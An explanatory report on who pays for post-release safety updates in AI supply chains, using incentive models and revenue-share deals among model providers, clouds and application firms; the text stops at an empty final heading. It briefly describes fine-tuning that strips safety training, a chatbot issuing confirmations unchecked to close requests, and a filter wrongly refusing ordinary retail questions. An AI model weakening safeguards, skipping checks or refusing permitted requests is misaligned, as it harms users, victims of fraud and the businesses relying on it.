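# Who Pays for Safety Updates in AI Supply Chains

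## What a safety update is and who handles it

An AI supply chain is the network of organisations that build an AI product and deliver it to users. One company may train a large general-purpose model, another may rent out the computers that run it, and a third may build an application around it for a particular trade. If someone discovers after release that the product can do harm, these firms must decide who will fix it and who will pay. No single firm controls the whole product, and the firm best able to fix it may gain little from doing so.

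Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, charted these networks from public documents. They started from 36 model providers, gathered news articles, press releases and company blogs dating from November 2022 to October 2026, and used a language model to extract the relationships they describe. After they dropped rarely mentioned names, 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links remained. They call an organisation upstream of another if it supplies something that the other's AI work depends on; the recipient is downstream. Models can pass through several companies. In one link in the data, for example, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses OpenAI's models under a licence from Microsoft's cloud. Public documents omit private deals, however, so a map based on them is a poor guide to who agreed to pay for repairs.

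### One message and the firms behind it

A hypothetical travel agency has a chatbot on its website. The *model provider* is the upstream firm that trained the underlying language model and sells access to it. A cloud marketplace runs the model on its own machines and resells that access. The marketplace is a *platform*, a firm that connects the others and sets the terms on which they deal. The booking assistant itself comes from an application firm, which built it on the model and rents it to travel agencies. The application firm is a *downstream firm*, one that builds, adapts or sells a product that runs on a provider's model.

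A traveller asks the chatbot whether she can move her flight to Lisbon. The website passes her question to the application firm's server, which adds standing instructions and her booking record, then sends everything to the marketplace. The model produces an answer there, which returns by the same route. In this arrangement, the model provider sees none of the text.

Payments go in the opposite direction. The traveller pays the agency for her trip, and the agency pays the application firm a monthly subscription. The application firm pays the marketplace for every token (a chunk of text, often a word or part of one), in cash or with *usage credits*, a balance it can spend only on that marketplace. The marketplace keeps a fixed percentage of those sales and passes the rest to the provider under a *revenue share*. Each extra message therefore earns money for the provider and the marketplace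 but adds to the application firm's costs without adding to its income.

Control is divided in a similar way. The provider decides how to train the model, the marketplace decides which versions to offer and to whom, and the application firm decides which instructions and records the model receives. The agency can do little more than switch the assistant off. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) describe a customer-service chatbot split in much the same way, and observe that each party can generally see and control only the components it manages.

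*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) compares the components of an AI product to a blended soup rather than Lego bricks, because it is hard to tell from the finished product which component produced which behaviour. The paper also defines "dispersed control", in which an upstream change has effects that no downstream adjustment can reverse. An application firm facing such effects has to persuade its supplier to address them or find another supplier.

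Not every product depends on such a chain. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, distinguishes three kinds of system: those that call another firm's model over a network, as the chatbot does; those that a firm builds in-house; and those that a supplier builds or adapts for one customer. A firm that builds in-house can decide on a repair and pay for it from one budget.

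### What counts as a safety update

A *safety update* is a change made after release to reduce harm. Suppose a fraudster gets the travel chatbot to write convincing fake booking confirmations, then emails them to strangers with a link to a fake payment page. Anything the firms now do to stop him is a safety update.

Letting the chatbot book trains as well as flights would be a capability upgrade, and stopping it from crashing on long itineraries would be a reliability fix. The distinction matters because firms have different financial incentives for each kind of update. New abilities give a firm something to sell, and crashes annoy paying customers, but the victims of the forged confirmations may never have dealt with any of the firms. In practice, one new model version often combines all three kinds of change, which makes it hard to tell how much of the cost was for safety.

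Safety work before release falls mostly on the provider, before anyone has built a business on the model. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) argues that tests before release will miss some risks because models have so many possible uses, and because certain faults appear only when a model interacts with hostile users or other systems. New techniques, such as connecting a model to outside tools, can also make a released model more capable than the one its developer tested.

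### The forms an update can take

Retraining changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. In the fraud case, the provider would train the model on examples until it stopped producing forged confirmations. A *safety filter* is a separate classifier that checks requests or outputs and blocks those it rates as dangerous, without changing the model's weights. Changing an instruction is simpler still. The application firm adds a line to its standing text that restricts confirmations to bookings in the agency's records.

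*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a middle option between retraining a model and giving it a written instruction, for faults that cannot wait for the next major version. The vendor trains a short string of numbers, equivalent to 50 tokens, which the customer places in front of every input. Training teaches the patched model first to imitate a safer model's answers, then to prefer those answers to its own earlier ones. For the open model Llama-2-7B, the patch adds 0.003 per cent to the parameter count. In the paper's tests, patches reduced toxic and biased output to roughly the level of the safer models, while the instruction "Generate safe responses" barely reduced toxicity. The tests used fairly small open models, so they are weak evidence about the largest commercial systems.

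A *usage limit* restricts how much people may use a model, who may use it or what they may use it for. O'Brien, Ee and Williams list options such as blocking individual accounts, capping the number of prompts per hour and banning high-stakes applications. In one of their scenarios, a company reimposes an hourly cap after an incident but exempts customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services.

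Withdrawal, the bluntest form of safety update, takes a model version out of service. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. *Deployment Corrections* notes that few products depended on either model by then.

Which firm can make each change depends on how the provider releases the model. Customers of a *hosted* model send text to someone else's servers. With an *open-weight* model, the provider has published the weights for others to download.

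| Form of update | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The provider; a downstream firm only if the provider offers fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) | Anyone with the weights, the skill and the computing power |
| Safety filter | Provider, marketplace or application firm, each on text that passes through its own systems | Whoever runs the model; the provider can publish a filter but cannot impose it |
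| Changed instruction | The application firm; the provider for any instructions of its own | Whoever runs the model |
| Usage limit | Provider or marketplace for business accounts; application firm for individual travellers | Whoever runs the model; the provider only through licence terms |
| Withdrawal | Provider or marketplace for the model; application firm for the chatbot | The provider can stop distribution, but existing copies keep running |

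A provider that has published a model's weights cannot recall them. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of an April 2024 workshop with the code-hosting company GitHub, says the original developer will in effect be unable to shut down systems that others build on its model. A hosting service that runs an open-weight model online for its customers can monitor use and enforce its terms, but it may have no way to monitor use once a customer downloads the weights to its own machines.

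Downstream firms can also undo safety work, sometimes without knowing it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reviews experiments in which fine-tuning cheaply removed a model's safety training and left its abilities largely intact. In one study, fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets weakened the safeguards of both open models and models that customers can use only over a network. The travel application firm could weaken its chatbot's safeguards by training it on old customer emails to improve its tone. Adding tools and improving prompts can also raise risk, since they make the model more capable at little cost.

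The same firms can also lower risk, because they know their trade and can spot and fix faults that a general-purpose developer would not recognise. Williams and colleagues found few verifiable cases in which a downstream modification caused concrete harm, and suggest this may be partly because the causal link is hard to prove. The experiments show that a careless modification can weaken safeguards, but it is not known how often this harms anyone.

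### Finding, building, installing, paying

People who speak of "fixing" a model usually treat four separate jobs as one: finding the fault, building the fix, installing it, and bearing the cost. In the fraud case, a bank might be the first to notice the fault, when its customers report false payment pages. The provider might build the fix, the marketplace and the application firm might each have to install it, and the agency might lose bookings because of it.

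Finding a problem is hard when nobody sees the whole chain. The agency knows about the complaints but cannot inspect the model, while the provider that can inspect it has not heard about them. Brown notes that firms dealing directly with customers may lack the power, access or capability to address every risk, and concludes that they need a way to report problems up the chain to the supplier best placed to fix them. Even then, the parties may disagree about whose component is at fault.

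The patch that Arif and colleagues designed is the clearest example of an update that the vendor builds and the customer installs. If the customer doesn't install it, the vendor has spent its money and the fault remains. The provider of a hosted model can change what customers receive without their doing anything, though many customers prefer to stay on a fixed version, a practice known as *version pinning*.

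Paying for the fix is also different from compensating the people the fault has already hurt. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes recourse, which halts a harm, from repair, which corrects it, reparation, which compensates for it, and prevention, which stops it from arising. Switching off the travel chatbot would be recourse, but it would not return any money to the people who paid the fraudster.

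The cost itself has five parts:

- **Development:** engineers must reproduce the fault, collect examples and design a remedy.
- **Computing:** a retraining run is a single large expense, while a filter adds a small one to every message for as long as it operates.
- **Retesting:** each downstream firm has to check that its product still works with the changed model.
- **False refusals:** a safety filter or the model itself may block a harmless request, such as that of a traveller who wants her real confirmation in Portuguese.
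- **Lost sales:** usage limits and withdrawals turn away paying customers, and some of them move to a competitor.

Development and computing costs are the easiest to see because they appear in the accounts of the firm that builds the fix. Retesting costs are spread across many firms. Suppose the provider spends 200 working days on a new version, and 500 downstream firms then spend two days each checking their products against it. The checking takes 1,000 working days in total, five times as many as the development, and the provider pays for none of it.

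False refusals also affect firms across the supply chain that did not choose the filter's settings. Hopkins and colleagues give the example of a retailer whose hired chatbot refuses questions about cleaning products and BB guns, which the shop sells as ordinary merchandise but the upstream provider treats as unacceptable topics. The retailer has to deal with the frustrated customers. Whether it also pays for the blocked messages depends on the provider's billing rules.

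### Why the firms may do too little

One way such a division of work goes wrong is through what economists call an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the decision or the contract. Say a fix for the forged confirmations would cost the provider $100,000, save it $60,000 in complaints and damaged reputation, and spare strangers $200,000 in fraud. The fix is worth making because its total benefit of $260,000 exceeds its cost, but a provider that counts only its own gain will not make it.

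The outsider can also be another business in the chain. Hopkins and colleagues imagine hospitals that use one firm's software to transcribe doctors' notes and another firm's model to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from those notes. An update improves the transcription overall but makes it less accurate on a few medical terms when doctors with certain accents say them. The sepsis predictions get worse, and several hospitals decline to renew their contracts with the prediction firm. The transcription firm may never learn that its update caused the other firm to lose those customers.

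*Moral hazard* occurs when a party takes too little care because others cannot verify its effort and it does not bear the full consequences. For example, the application firm may promise to read chat logs for signs of fraud, but the provider cannot tell whether the firm's staff read them closely or skim a handful each month. If they skim, strangers bear most of the loss.

*Free riding* means cutting one's own effort because another party's effort will do the job. When the provider installs a filter against forged documents, the application firm may drop its own, even though that filter could recognize a genuine confirmation from the agency. Unlike moral hazard, this can happen even when all parties can see what the others are doing. If the provider has meanwhile relaxed its filter because it assumes application firms run their own, the forgeries get past both companies.

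Firms could in principle write all of these duties into their agreements. Most agreements will still be *incomplete contracts*, which don't settle every case that matters, because nobody can list in advance faults that the model's own makers haven't yet found. The application firm's agreement may fix the price per token and the hours of service, yet leave open who pays when a filter against forged confirmations starts blocking real ones. Legal duties fill some of these gaps, and bargaining power fills others. Hopkins and colleagues point out that a provider with few competitors can offer non-negotiable terms that disclaim responsibility, leaving the firms downstream with the damage to their reputations and the regulatory risk.

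## How sharing revenue weakens both sides' effort

A firm that shares its revenue pays the whole cost of an improvement but receives only part of the extra revenue. Suppose the application firm behind the travel chatbot paid the model provider half of its subscription income instead of a price per token. A better filter against forged confirmations would cost $100,000 and bring in $150,000 of new subscriptions. Whichever firm built it would spend $100,000 and receive $75,000, so neither would build it, although together they would gain $50,000.

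Changing the split would strengthen one firm's incentive to invest but weaken the other's. With 70 per cent of the revenue, the provider would receive $105,000 and build the filter. The application firm would keep only 30 per cent, so it would reject any improvement of its own that brought in less than $3.33 for each dollar spent.

Much of the firms' work, such as the provider's search for faults, is too hard for the other side to check. If the firms could verify each other's work, they could write it into the contract and split the cost.

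### Why no split gives both firms the right incentive

The economist Bengt Holmström proved in "Moral Hazard in Teams" (1982) that partners cannot solve this problem by changing how they split the revenue. In his model, each partner chooses how much effort to make, which the others cannot observe, and bears the cost of that effort alone. Their combined efforts produce revenue, and the partners divide all of it by a rule that depends only on the total.

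Joint profit is highest when each partner works until one more dollar of effort adds just one dollar of joint revenue. A partner will do this voluntarily only if its own pay rises by a full dollar whenever joint revenue does. With two partners, total pay would then have to rise by two dollars for every extra dollar of revenue, but they have only that one dollar to divide. Let s₁(x) and s₂(x) be the payments when revenue is x. Efficient effort needs both slopes, s₁′ and s₂′, to equal 1, but s₁(x) + s₂(x) = x means they must add up to 1.

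Penalties do not help as long as the money stays inside the partnership. If one partner pays a fine when revenue misses a target, the other partner collects it, even though that partner may have caused the shortfall.

Holmström's remedy is an outside party that pays the partners only if revenue reaches the efficient level and otherwise keeps the money, so a partner that slacks loses its whole payment. Alchian and Demsetz had argued in 1972 that a team needs an owner to watch its members, but Holmström's outsider only has to be able to hold money that the partners would otherwise divide.

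### A game with two firms and one level of safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) apply this kind of reasoning to AI in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. Most of the paper is about legally required minimum safety levels, but its simplest game also has a solution without a required minimum.

The provider moves first and brings the product's safety from zero to b₀. The downstream firm then raises it to b₁. The product earns r for every unit of final safety, of which the provider receives a fraction d and the downstream firm the rest. Costs are quadratic, so twice the effort costs four times as much, and c₀ and c₁ measure how expensive safety work is for each firm. Their profits are:

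Provider: d·r·b₁ − c₀·b₀²

Downstream firm: (1 − d)·r·b₁ − c₁·(b₁ − b₀)²

The solution starts from the last move. One more unit of safety earns the downstream firm (1 − d)r and costs it 2c₁(b₁ − b₀) at the margin. It stops where the two are equal:

b₁ = b₀ + (1 − d)r / (2c₁)

The amount it adds does not depend on b₀. The provider can therefore count on each unit of its own work raising final safety by one unit, which earns it dr and costs it 2c₀b₀ at the margin:

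b₀ = dr / (2c₀)

A single owner of both firms would count the whole of r at each stage and choose the efficient amount of work, which is r/(2c₀) for the provider and r/(2c₁) for the downstream firm. When the firms are separate, each counts only its share of r and does that share of the efficient amount, so a provider with 30 per cent of the revenue does 30 per cent of the efficient work.

When r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the two sides split revenue evenly, safety is 0.5, as Laufer and colleagues also report. The other numbers below are calculated from their published formulas. The units have no meaning outside the game, so only the comparisons matter.

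| Case | Provider's effort | Downstream firm's effort | Final safety | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal costs, even split | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Equal costs, joint optimum | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Downstream cost four times higher, even split | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.3125 | 0.234 |
| Same costs, provider gets 80 per cent | 0.4 | 0.025 | 0.425 | 0.263 |
| Same costs, provider gets everything | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
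| Same costs, joint optimum | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.313 |

When the firms have equal costs, sharing revenue halves safety and costs them a quarter of their possible profit. Both would be better off if each contributed 0.5 to safety, but a promise to do so would not hold. If the provider kept its promise, the downstream firm could raise its own profit from 0.25 to 0.3125 by contributing only 0.25. The provider's profit would then fall to 0.125, below the 0.1875 it would have made without any promise. Laufer and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma and note that both firms would pay for a way to bind each other.

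Holmström's outsider could, in theory, hold both firms to the efficient level of effort. Say it charges each firm a fee of 0.5 in advance and pays each firm 1 for every unit of safety, so that its payments total twice what the product earns. Both firms then put in 0.5, safety reaches 1, each firm keeps a profit of 0.25 and the outsider breaks even. But if the provider halved its effort, safety would fall to 0.75. The outsider would then hold 1.75 in fees and revenue and owe only 1.5, so it gains when the firms fall short. Eswaran and Kotwal objected in "The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking" (1984) that the outsider could secretly pay one partner to slack. A bribe of 0.1 would be enough here, since the provider would lose only 0.0625 by halving its effort.

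The outsider must also have no part in the work. A cloud marketplace that takes a cut of sales would not qualify, because it chooses which model versions to offer and may run its own filters. It is better seen as a third partner, which makes the shortfall worse. If three firms with equal costs split the revenue equally, each does a third of the efficient amount of work. Safety stays at 0.5 while the joint optimum rises to 1.5.

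The game treats the two firms' work as interchangeable, although the downstream firm cannot fix some upstream faults. It also assumes that the downstream firm can only add safety, although fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. Neither firm free rides in the strict sense here, because the downstream firm adds the same amount of safety however much the provider has done. If each further improvement in safety brought in less revenue than the last, more work by the provider would also lead the downstream firm to do less.

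### Why firms share revenue anyway

One firm could instead pay the other a fixed sum and keep all the revenue. That solves the problem if only the paying firm's effort matters. But if the other firm's effort matters too, that firm has no financial reason to keep working once it has been paid.

Bhattacharyya and Lafontaine studied this two-sided moral hazard in "Double-Sided Moral Hazard and the Nature of Share Contracts" (1995). In franchising, one of their main examples, the franchisor maintains the brand and the franchisee runs the shop. A share of sales gives each of them some reason to keep working. They show that a simple contract, with a constant percentage and a fixed payment, can do as well as any more complex rule for dividing the revenue. Under certain assumptions about costs and production, the best percentage is also the same for large and small businesses, which may be why franchisors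 tend to charge all their outlets the same royalty.

In the AI game, too, the provider's share that maximises joint profit, c₁/(c₀ + c₁), does not depend on r, so the best split is the same for a product that earns ten times as much. When safety work costs the downstream firm four times as much as the provider, this share is 80 per cent. Moving from an even split to this one raises safety from 0.3125 to 0.425, because more of the reward goes to the firm that can do the work more cheaply.

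The downstream firm would not accept this change without compensation, since its profit would fall from 0.141 to 0.083. But the provider's profit would rise by 0.086, so it could offer a fixed payment of 0.07 and leave both firms better off. The split that maximizes joint profit is still not the safest. If the provider received all the revenue, safety would rise to 0.5, but joint profit would fall because the downstream firm would do nothing and the provider's last units of effort would cost more than they should.

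Bargaining may lead to a different percentage. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) had earlier examined how a provider and a specialist firm agree on a split before either invests. In that paper the firms invest in the product's performance, but the sequence of moves is the same. They can agree to share even when one has much higher costs, partly because a specialist can refuse the deal and, if it is the only one, stop the product from existing. A firm with all the bargaining power may also choose to give up some of the revenue. In the example with unequal costs, a downstream firm in that position would leave the provider about 43 per cent, because it profits from the provider's cheaper work.

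The 2023 paper sorts specialists into those that contribute, those that sell the product without adding anything, and those that stay out. With the quadratic costs of the safety game, the first bit of effort costs almost nothing, so a downstream firm with any share of the revenue contributes something. Real safety work often has a fixed upfront cost. A small application firm might have to hire an engineer before it could test even one filter, and if its share of the extra sales doesn't cover the engineer's salary, it will sell the model unchanged.

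### When buyers do not notice safety

All of these results assume that a safer product earns more. They depend heavily on this assumption because both firms' efforts are proportional to r. If buyers notice only a fifth of the safety they receive, r falls from 1 to 0.2. With equal costs and an even split, the provider's effort then drops from 0.25 to 0.05 and final safety from 0.5 to 0.1.

Merging the firms would not help much in this example. A single owner would still earn only what buyers notice, so it would stop at 0.2. If each unit of safety is still worth 1 in total to the people it protects, the right level remains 1. Buyers' failure to notice accounts for 0.8 of the total shortfall of 0.9, and the revenue share accounts for the other 0.1. A better contract between the firms would therefore close only a small part of the gap.

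How much buyers notice probably depends on whom a fault hurts. Business customers have reason to pay for protection of their own data and systems, and some firms hope to sell it to them. In CRN's *Microsoft, OpenAI Alter Partnership Terms, Revenue Share*, Dawn Sizer, who runs a company that resells Microsoft products, said that making popular AI products safe and secure for business users was an opportunity for businesses like hers. Because she sells to this market, her view is weak evidence of what buyers will pay. A travel agency has less reason to pay for a filter that protects strangers from forged confirmations, unless the fraud becomes public and puts off its own customers. Laufer and colleagues point out that neither firm ever invests in an attribute that costs money and brings in no revenue.

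### Measured work and unmeasured work

Firms also have to choose between safety and other work. Holmström and Paul Milgrom examined such choices in "Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses" (1991). If an employer rewards a task it can measure but cannot measure another, a worker with limited time shifts towards the rewarded task. In their best-known example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may teach what the test covers and neglect curiosity or clear speech. In some cases a fixed wage is better than a bonus, even if the employer can measure part of the job quite well.

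Completed tasks, like sales, are easy to measure. According to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*, OpenAI has begun to let some large customers pay only when its AI finishes a job, such as handling a customer support request. The provider of a travel chatbot on these terms would be paid for each request the chatbot closes. The chatbot would close a request faster by issuing the confirmation a user asks for than by first checking the booking record, which might stop it from closing the request at all. The theory therefore predicts that the provider will work on speed and completion unless the contract also counts forged confirmations, but the report on OpenAI's pricing is not evidence that this has happened.

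In a second version of their game, Laufer and colleagues let firms invest in performance as well as safety. A "cross-term" in the cost formula sets how much work on one raises the cost of work on the other. In their simulations without regulation, investment in both falls as the cross-term rises. At high values, the firms invest only in performance, even though safety would have paid them equally well.

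Safety does even worse when it earns less than performance. In an example that again has equal costs and an even split, a unit of performance earns 1 and a unit of safety earns 0.2. With a cross-term of zero, the two firms' combined work brings safety to 0.1, as before. A cross-term of 0.1 cuts this to about 0.05, and at 0.2 both firms stop safety work, although buyers would still pay something for it. These figures are also calculated from the published formulas.

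The cross-term can also be negative. Teaching a model to follow instructions more exactly might make it both more useful and harder to misuse, so that each kind of work makes the other easier. With a cross-term of −0.2, safety roughly doubles to 0.21. A revenue share is therefore most likely to pay for safety updates that also improve the product.

Holmström and Milgrom's advice to weaken the reward for measured work applies only partly to the AI game. Their worker does some of every task without a bonus, out of habit or pride, and a strong bonus for measured work draws effort away from other tasks. In the AI game, firms do nothing without payment, so a smaller revenue share reduces both performance and safety. A lower sales incentive protects safety only if the firm has another reason to care about it. Their other suggestion, to give measured and unmeasured tasks to different people, is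 easier to apply. A firm could assign safety updates to staff whose budget and pay do not depend on sales.

### Revenue shares at Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, makes many of its sales through arrangements like the one behind the travel chatbot. Amazon, Google and Microsoft bill the customer, keep a fee and pass on the rest, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, which describes the company's filing for a share sale. Cloud marketplaces brought in 11 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and 48 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, which draws on the same filing. Fees to sales partners, including the cloud firms, were $2.7 billion higher in that half-year than a year earlier.

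Anthropic warns investors that the cloud firms could favour their own models. They could do the same in safety work, because a cloud firm receives only a fee when it sells Claude but keeps the revenue from its own model. If the two sell equally well, the firm is likely to earn more from an engineer's time spent on its own model.

The agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft is more complicated because Microsoft is OpenAI's cloud supplier, its shareholder and a seller of its models. Until 2026, each company paid the other a share of some of its revenue. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) published the same list of new terms. Under these terms, Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, regardless of OpenAI's technical progress, but with a cap on the total.

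The companies published neither the percentage nor the size of the cap. A press report, *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, puts the rate at 20 per cent. The cap is less certain. The Information reported in May that it was $38 billion, citing one person with knowledge of the arrangement, but Reuters said in *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* that it could not immediately verify this. If both numbers are right, OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion of revenue subject to sharing.

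Below the cap, OpenAI keeps 80 cents of each extra dollar of that revenue and Microsoft gets 20. Above the cap, OpenAI keeps the whole dollar, so its reward for work that raises sales grows by a quarter, and Microsoft's reward from the revenue share disappears.

With OpenAI as the provider and Microsoft as the downstream firm, the game gives a rough idea of how this could affect safety. If their costs are equal, final safety stays at 0.5, because OpenAI's effort rises as much as Microsoft's falls. If the work costs Microsoft four times as much, safety rises from 0.425 to 0.5. If it costs OpenAI four times as much, safety falls from 0.2 to 0.125. So a cap raises safety when the firm that stops paying can do the work more cheaply than the other firm, and lowers it when that firm's costs are higher.

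A cap on shared revenue can change incentives long before OpenAI reaches it. If OpenAI is certain to pay the full $38 billion before the end of 2030, another $1 billion of sales today makes it pay $200 million sooner but adds nothing to the total. Apart from interest, OpenAI therefore keeps all of the extra revenue, and the share works like a fixed debt. If OpenAI is certain to stay below the cap, the cap has no effect. The end date also matters, because some safety work increases sales slowly, by improving reputation, and the announced payments do not cover sales made after 2030.

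Microsoft would still have reasons to care about OpenAI's sales once the payments stopped. It owns 27 per cent of OpenAI, which has committed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, according to CentrumXP's *Microsoft wyjawia, ile zarobił na partnerstwie z OpenAI*. The same article reports that Microsoft's commercial agreements with OpenAI brought in $24.1 billion in the 2026 fiscal year. 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) reports that they brought in about $10 billion in one later quarter, nearly 11 per cent of Microsoft's revenue. The annual figure combines cloud services with the revenue share, so it does not show how much Microsoft would lose when the share ends.

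Neither company's announcement of the new terms mentions who pays for safety updates, and no source shows that the revenue share, the cap or the April changes have affected either firm's safety work.

Until April, Microsoft paid OpenAI a share of the revenue from sales that Microsoft made itself. ByteDance, which already uses OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, was in advanced talks to spend roughly $500 million more there, mainly on those models, according to The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI*. Under the new terms, Microsoft would owe OpenAI no share of that money. OpenAI would still have reason to fix a fault that also affected its own customers, but it would have no revenue share to motivate it to fix a fault that appeared only in ByteDance's products.

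## Token fees, subscriptions and usage credits

An application firm can pay the model provider a fee per token or a flat fee for access instead of sharing revenue. The type of fee affects how much the firm uses the model and how much of a safety fix's value goes to the provider that built it.

### Each firm adds its own margin

In "Vertical Integration and Antitrust Policy" (1950), the economist Joseph Spengler described a problem with per-unit prices. When two firms with market power sell in sequence, each adds a margin to its costs and ignores the sales the other loses as a result. The final price is higher than a single owner of both firms would charge, so customers buy less and the two firms earn less in total. Economists call this *double marginalization*. Spengler used it to argue that a merger between a supplier and its customer can lower prices.

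Suppose the application firm behind the travel chatbot charged agencies for each conversation rather than by the month. Each conversation costs the provider 20 cents of computing. The agencies would buy 100,000 conversations a day if they were free, and 1,000 fewer for every cent on the price. If each firm in turn sets the price that earns it the most, the results are:

| Firms that add a margin | Price per conversation | Conversations a day | Joint profit a day |
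|---|---|---|---|
| A single owner | 60 cents | 40,000 | $16,000 |
| Provider and application firm | 80 cents | 20,000 | $12,000 |
| Provider, marketplace and application firm | 90 cents | 10,000 | $7,000 |

With two firms, the provider can solve the problem by selling computing at its cost of 20 cents and charging a fixed $10,000 a day for access. The application firm would then choose the single owner's price of 60 cents and keep $6,000 a day after the fee, instead of $4,000. The provider would make $10,000 instead of $8,000, and the agencies would pay less.

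A margin on tokens also discourages safety checks that use tokens. Suppose the application firm could have the model reread each answer for signs of a forged confirmation. Per conversation, the check takes one cent of computing and saves the firm two cents in complaints, but the provider bills three cents. The firm will not run the check, although the two firms together would gain a cent. Total harm may still fall even while each conversation is less safe, because lower use leaves fewer conversations in which something can go wrong.

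A subscription with unlimited use leads the buyer to use too much rather than too little, because an extra message costs the provider money but is free to the buyer. To remove double marginalization, the provider instead charges a fixed fee and sells tokens at cost.

### Who pays for safety training

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) compares these two kinds of fee in a market with one provider and several competing downstream firms. In its example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancellations. Such accidents cost the agencies money through lost reputation or penalties. The provider bears none of these losses, so its only reason to make the model safer is that the agencies will pay more for a safer one.

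The firms move in four stages:

1. The provider decides how many examples to collect for safety training.
2. Each downstream firm bargains separately with the provider over its fee.
3. Each downstream firm decides how many examples of its own to add.
4. The downstream firms choose how much to sell, and demand sets the prices.

More training data means fewer accidents, but each further example helps less than the last. A downstream firm's cost per unit sold is

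a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where n is the provider's number of examples and k the firm's own. The cost a would remain even with perfect training, b is the size of the accident cost that training can reduce, and β sets how quickly it falls. The transfer parameter ρ lies between 0 and 1, because the provider's general examples suit a particular trade less well than the firm's own. At ρ = 0.5, 100 of the provider's examples do the work of 10 of the firm's. The model's safety before any extra training counts as one example in n.

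As in the game by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, the solution starts from the later moves. Each downstream firm has a target level of safety, k_m, at which one more example would cost as much as it saved. The firm adds just enough to reach it:

k = k_m − n^ρ, or zero if the provider has already reached the target

In the earlier game, the downstream firm added the same amount of safety no matter how much the provider had done. Here, it free rides completely. If the provider does extra safety work equivalent to ten of the firm's examples, the firm collects ten fewer, and its product is exactly as safe as before.

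The provider still has a reason to invest, because one set of its examples can save each of five customers the cost of collecting its own. But the provider recovers only part of that total saving through its fee. It has already spent the money before bargaining starts, so no customer has to cover the cost, and each gives up only a fraction of its own gain. With equal bargaining power and a flat fee, a customer that saves $100 pays $50 more. Tsoy points out that the customers would together be willing to pay the provider to do more, but they don't because each bargains alone.

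### Why a token fee returns less than a flat fee

A flat fee of one dollar costs a downstream firm one dollar. If the provider collects the same dollar through the price of tokens, the firm's cost per sale rises, it sells less, and its rivals expand. Its total loss for each dollar that reaches the provider is

R = 2(2 + γ(m − 2)) / ((2 − γ)(2 + γ(m − 1)))

where m is the number of downstream firms and γ is the substitutability of their products, from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. For two firms with γ = 0.5, R is about 1.07. For five firms with γ = 0.8, it is about 1.41. A firm that saves $100 and gives up half of it therefore passes on $50 through a flat fee, but only about $47 or $35 through a token fee.

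This changes how much the provider invests. As long as the downstream firms also invest and the provider does more than the minimum, Tsoy's Theorem 5.2 gives the provider's number of examples as

n = (m·φ·ρ·λ / (R·λ_p))^(1/(1 − ρ))

Here φ is the provider's bargaining power, λ is the cost of one example to a downstream firm and λ_p is its cost to the provider. With flat fees, R is replaced by 1. At ρ = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so switching from token fees to flat fees multiplies n by R². This raises n by about 14 per cent for the two firms and almost doubles it for the five. These figures are calculated from the theorem; Tsoy does not report them. Since n includes the model's starting level of one, the provider's new spending rises by a slightly larger percentage.

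The table shows the case of five firms, assuming equal bargaining power, a cost of 1 per example for the provider and 10 for a downstream firm, and a target level of 20. The last row shows the cheapest way for the firms to reach that target together.

| Arrangement | Provider's examples | Own examples per downstream firm | Total cost of new examples | Safety level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token fee | 79 | 11.1 | 634 | 20 |
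| Flat fee | 156 | 7.5 | 530 | 20 |
| Lowest total cost | 400 | 0 | 399 | 20 |

Each chatbot is equally safe in all three rows, so travellers would notice no difference. The flat fee cuts the total cost by about 16 per cent because it moves work to the provider, which can do it once for all its customers. The flat fee raises the final level of safety only if the provider does so much that its customers stop investing, which becomes more likely as the number of customers grows.

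The gap between the fees comes from competition between the downstream firms rather than from double marginalization (Spengler's effect). If their products did not compete at all, R would be 1 and both fees would lead to the same investment. Tsoy assumes that accident costs and the savings from using AI are small compared with the value of the product, which also keeps the provider's margin small. The loss from double marginalization is then too small to appear in the formulas. Where margins are large, this loss would be a further reason to prefer flat fees.

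In this model, the provider trains first and agrees the fee afterwards, whereas a safety update comes after release, when many customers already have a contract. Until the contract is up for renewal, a provider on a flat fee earns nothing extra from a fix, except by keeping customers who might otherwise leave. A provider with a margin on tokens earns more immediately if the fix increases usage. The token fee may therefore give the provider a stronger incentive to fix faults that appear in the middle of a long contract.

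### Why competing firms may invest more than suits the industry

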